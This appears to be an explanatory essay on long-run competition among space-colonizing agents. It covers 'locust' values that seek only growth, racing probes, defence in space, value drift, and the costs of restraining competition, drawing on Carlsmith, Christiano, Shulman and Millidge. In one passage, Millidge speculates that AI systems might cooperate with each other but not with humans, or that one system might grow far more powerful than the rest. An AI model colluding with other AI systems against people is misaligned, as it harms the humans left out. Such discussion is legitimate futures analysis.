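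If every colonist wants to use the stars for something, all of them would gain by agreeing to slow down. But the model also suggests that, over many generations, colonists who value speed for its own sake could come to dominate the front. That would make the problem harder, because they would have no interest in an agreement. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. After that era, there might be nobody at the front willing to agree to slow down.

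### Agents that want to burn resources

Carlsmith uses "locust-like" for values that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carl Shulman had earlier used "Locusts" for a civilisation that cares only about expanding. In Carlsmith's example, an agent arrives in a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one about 1% faster. An AI that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips would hate to do this. It would burn galaxies only to keep up with somebody else, so it would gladly sign a treaty under which nobody burns them.

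A locust would use the galaxy only for growth, so the treaty would take away what it wants and give it nothing in return. A treaty on weapons would have the same problem if locusts enjoy building them. Others might offer a locust resources to stop, but it would accept only an offer that let it grow even faster, and that would use up some of the resources they were trying to save. Joe Carlsmith says in a podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, that those who want to use the resources for something else are in the worst bargaining position.

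When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that the example was a little unfair, because he had searched all possible values and picked those of agents who want exactly the waste that others hope to prevent. Few people would deny that some conceivable values could have an advantage over their own, and a real contest might not include any locusts.

But an agent can be partly like a locust. Someone who first wants money in order to help people may come to want it for its own sake. If that makes them better at getting money, competition will favour the change. Carlsmith lists several other advantages that bad values might have, such as a willingness to lie or exploit people, but he finds locusts the most worrying.

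### Expanding first and spending later

Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness or growth for its own sake. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can put off making people happy and gather resources as hard as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself.

Evolution has produced animals that want food and offspring because animals can't plan far ahead. An animal that valued something else wouldn't work out that it had to eat and breed first. Parents also can't choose their children's values, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the staff it hires. Christiano thought that machines could remove both limits, since they could plan over long periods and pass on their goals exactly. Selection would then favour patience in politics as well as in saving. People who care about politics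 a century from now will use their influence to shape politics then, not to win today's disputes.

He expected most people's wishes for the distant future to be fairly altruistic. Judged by his own values, he thought the result of successful bargaining might be 10 times worse than a future shaped by those values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. This is a guess about people, and is little evidence of how they would do against a patient agent that seeks only growth.

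Shulman had imagined such a contest between the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people living rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians' probes need to carry extra instructions to create those lives later. But any probe that can cross space and build more probes already has to store a vast amount of information, so he guessed that the instructions might add only a billionth. Fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data, so he concluded that the instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

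Whether such a delay matters depends on how far the race goes. If the two civilisations start at the same time from stars ten light years apart, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, the slower side is first to reach every star within a ball of space on its own side, and the Locusts are first to reach all the others. The size of the ball depends on the difference in speed.

| The Locusts' advantage in speed | Width of the region the slower side reaches first |
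|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| 1 part in a million | 10 million light years |
| 1% | 1,000 light years |

Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years. The Locusts would therefore get barely more than half of these galaxies if their speed advantage were a trillionth, but almost all of them if it were 1%. If the Eudaimonians already travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, no rival can be more than about 0.1% faster, but even that advantage would leave the Eudaimonians a region only 10,000 light years wide.

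So the instructions don't matter, but burning galaxies for speed could matter a lot. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. They would stop as the reachable universe filled up, because there would be nowhere left to race to. The outermost galaxies make up a large part of the total. If both sides burned everything in the first 90% of the distance they could travel, about 27% of the volume would be left. The Eudaimonians could use half of that, or about 14% of the whole, compared with 50% if nobody had burned anything.

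Colonists might need to burn far fewer resources. *Relativistic Colonization* reports a claim by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. There would then be few generations of colonists, so selection would have little opportunity to change their values. But *Space races* points out that this method uses few resources because it isn't designed for speed, and that competitors might choose a different one.

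Christiano and Shulman therefore both have a good answer to the claim that any agent with a purpose beyond growth must lose. But neither shows that expanding quickly takes few resources. If gaining the last 1% of speed uses up a galaxy each time, agents that expand first may have much less left to use later.

### Whether settlers could hold what they reach

A conflict is defence-dominant if holding resources is much easier than seizing them. Carlsmith has heard many people say confidently that war in space would be defence-dominant, and he seems surprised by their confidence. One of them, replying to his talk, put the chance at perhaps 80% and estimated that people would lose about 20% of the value of the future if they did nothing to restrain locusts.

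The reasoning is that attackers have to use a lot of resources to cross enormous distances, so a settler could be fairly safe after spending a small part of its own on defence. The commenter also gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, and settlers who avoided building them would produce less. An attacker might also be able to set off something destructive, such as the explosion of a star. The commenter put the chance that agents could cause vacuum decay at around 40%, but treated it as a separate danger because nobody gains resources from it.

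The 20% figure is based on locusts taking everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. But defences protect only what an agent has already reached. If locusts are faster, they can claim most of the empty galaxies without a fight and then hold them easily. If they get half of all resources this way whenever defence is easier, the expected loss is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Strong defences also make it more valuable to arrive first, because nobody can later take a galaxy from its first owner.

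### Launching early and letting values drift

Another comment on Carlsmith's talk added that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. The disadvantage could be very large. If two civilisations ten light years apart both send probes at almost the speed of light, one that launches more than about ten years after the other won't be first to any unclaimed star. If both start from Earth, even a short delay could have that effect, although the delay would hardly change how many galaxies were within reach.

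People might avoid the delay by launching probes before they know what they want. Shulman suggested that probes could carry orders to obey instructions sent after them. The probes would claim territory while people at home kept thinking. But it may be too late to add safeguards once the probes have left. The comment about the race warned that racing could make it harder to put protection against locusts or vacuum decay in place everywhere.

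The plan also requires probes to keep the same goals for a very long time. Simple copying errors should be easy to prevent. If a stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, keeping three independent copies and using the majority value reduces the chance of error to about three in a trillion. Shulman thought such methods would make harmful mutations far rarer in machines than in living things.

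Learning is harder to guard against, because a probe that can deal with surprises may also change its values. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, noted in December 2025 that a probe billions of light years from its makers could exchange only a few messages with them and would mostly have to act alone. He reasoned that makers who expected the probe to develop different values would have no reason to send it.

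Makers who didn't care what their successors wanted could send it anyway. Carlsmith lists this as another way the assumption could fail, since such agents save the resources that others use to keep values stable. Their original goals may not survive either, but other people would still have lost the territory.

A reader had raised a similar doubt about Christiano's argument, suggesting that an agent that plans for the long run and keeps its values might be too inefficient to survive among other kinds of agent, even if it would do well alone. Christiano answered that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He thought people would probably manage to build stable agents in time, but he put the chance below 90%. His answer works against a short-sighted rival, but less well against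 one that plans carefully for growth and lets everything else about its successors change.

### Could competition produce values that people would recognise?

Millidge questioned whether competition destroys good values. Evolution was harshly competitive, yet it produced creatures who love their friends and get angry at cheats. He argued that such feelings exist because cooperation is an excellent way to compete. A group whose members help one another can beat people who fight alone, as long as it can stop them from cheating one another. Ideas such as justice and honour help teach each generation how to do this.

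He also doubted that competition would leave only one kind of agent. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet many species coexist. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks. Carlsmith partly agrees. He doesn't think agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

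Millidge expects something like human values to emerge under certain conditions. Many agents must have roughly equal power and be able to gain by working together. They must also communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They mustn't be able to calculate exactly when cheating will benefit them, because agents that could would not need general rules such as "don't steal".

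AI systems might not meet these conditions. Millidge pointed out that one system could become much more powerful than the rest, and that very capable systems might have enough computing power to work out each betrayal in advance. Cooperation looks especially difficult at the front of Hanson's wave, because colonists there race for stars that only one of them can have, and seeds that fly apart at nearly the speed of light will rarely meet again. Millidge's account fits settled regions much better, since neighbours there have to deal with one another for a long time, but the race at the front may determine who settles those regions.

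In his ForeCast interview, Carlsmith argues against the idea that competition must be good because it made us. He imagines a small fish that creates bigger fish, which then eat it. A middle-sized fish can be glad that this process produced middle-sized fish and still have every reason to stop it before it produces bigger ones. He also thinks a few centuries of competition between political systems provide far too little evidence that free societies would win in the long run.

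Several readers of Millidge's talk objected that helping someone because it is useful isn't the same as caring about them. An agent that cooperates only as a tactic will betray its partner as soon as the tactic stops working. One reader compared such agents to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that AI systems might cooperate with each other but not with humans. His argument gives some reason to expect order and variety in a competitive future, but much less reason to expect kindness towards anyone too weak to be a useful ally.

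A future full of locusts might still have some value. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to win, because they would need to build excellent spaceships and understand the universe very well. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that understands itself and the world that well would also be conscious. If so, the locusts' lives might contain something of value, or a great deal of suffering. He thinks a very bad outcome is likely enough that people shouldn't simply let the competition run.

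### What it would take to prevent this

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. People could ban the creation of locusts, or prevent them from growing strong enough to matter. They could also limit space settlement, population growth, new technology or military power. In the ForeCast interview, he says a ban might be feasible if people agreed on it before any locusts had much power, and that the difficulty would depend on how often locust values arose.

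If agents that seek only growth arose only when somebody set out to build them, a majority could perhaps enforce a ban on them, much as it could enforce a ban on mergers between AI systems. But if they arose whenever agents varied and competed, enforcement would have to reach much further, because selection can take place among planets, companies and even the parts of a single large mind. Carlsmith told ForeCast that stopping every form of it would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism". He doesn't think people would need to go that far, since economies already forbid some kinds of competition and allow others.

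Even limited restraint requires someone with the power to impose it, and they may misuse that power. They could protect themselves from criticism, as monopolies and guilds have often kept out anyone who might do better. They could also prevent people from learning that their present values are mistaken. A civilisation that had suppressed its most competitive members might later meet aliens who hadn't, although Carlsmith suspects none are close enough to meet.

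An agreement among all parties would be less frightening than a world government, but it would have to last for a very long time while technology and the parties changed. Carlsmith told ForeCast that it is far from obvious that anyone could make such a commitment. He had also come to dislike the word "locust", because it treats some agents as pests before anybody has tried to bargain with them. Many agents value growth to some degree, so those who enforced a ban would have to decide how much was too much, and they could be tempted to set the limit just above their own level.

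Restraint would be easiest before anyone launched fast probes, because catching them afterwards might be almost impossible. But that is also when people would know least about what they wanted from the future. A system that could stop locusts everywhere might also be able to prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.
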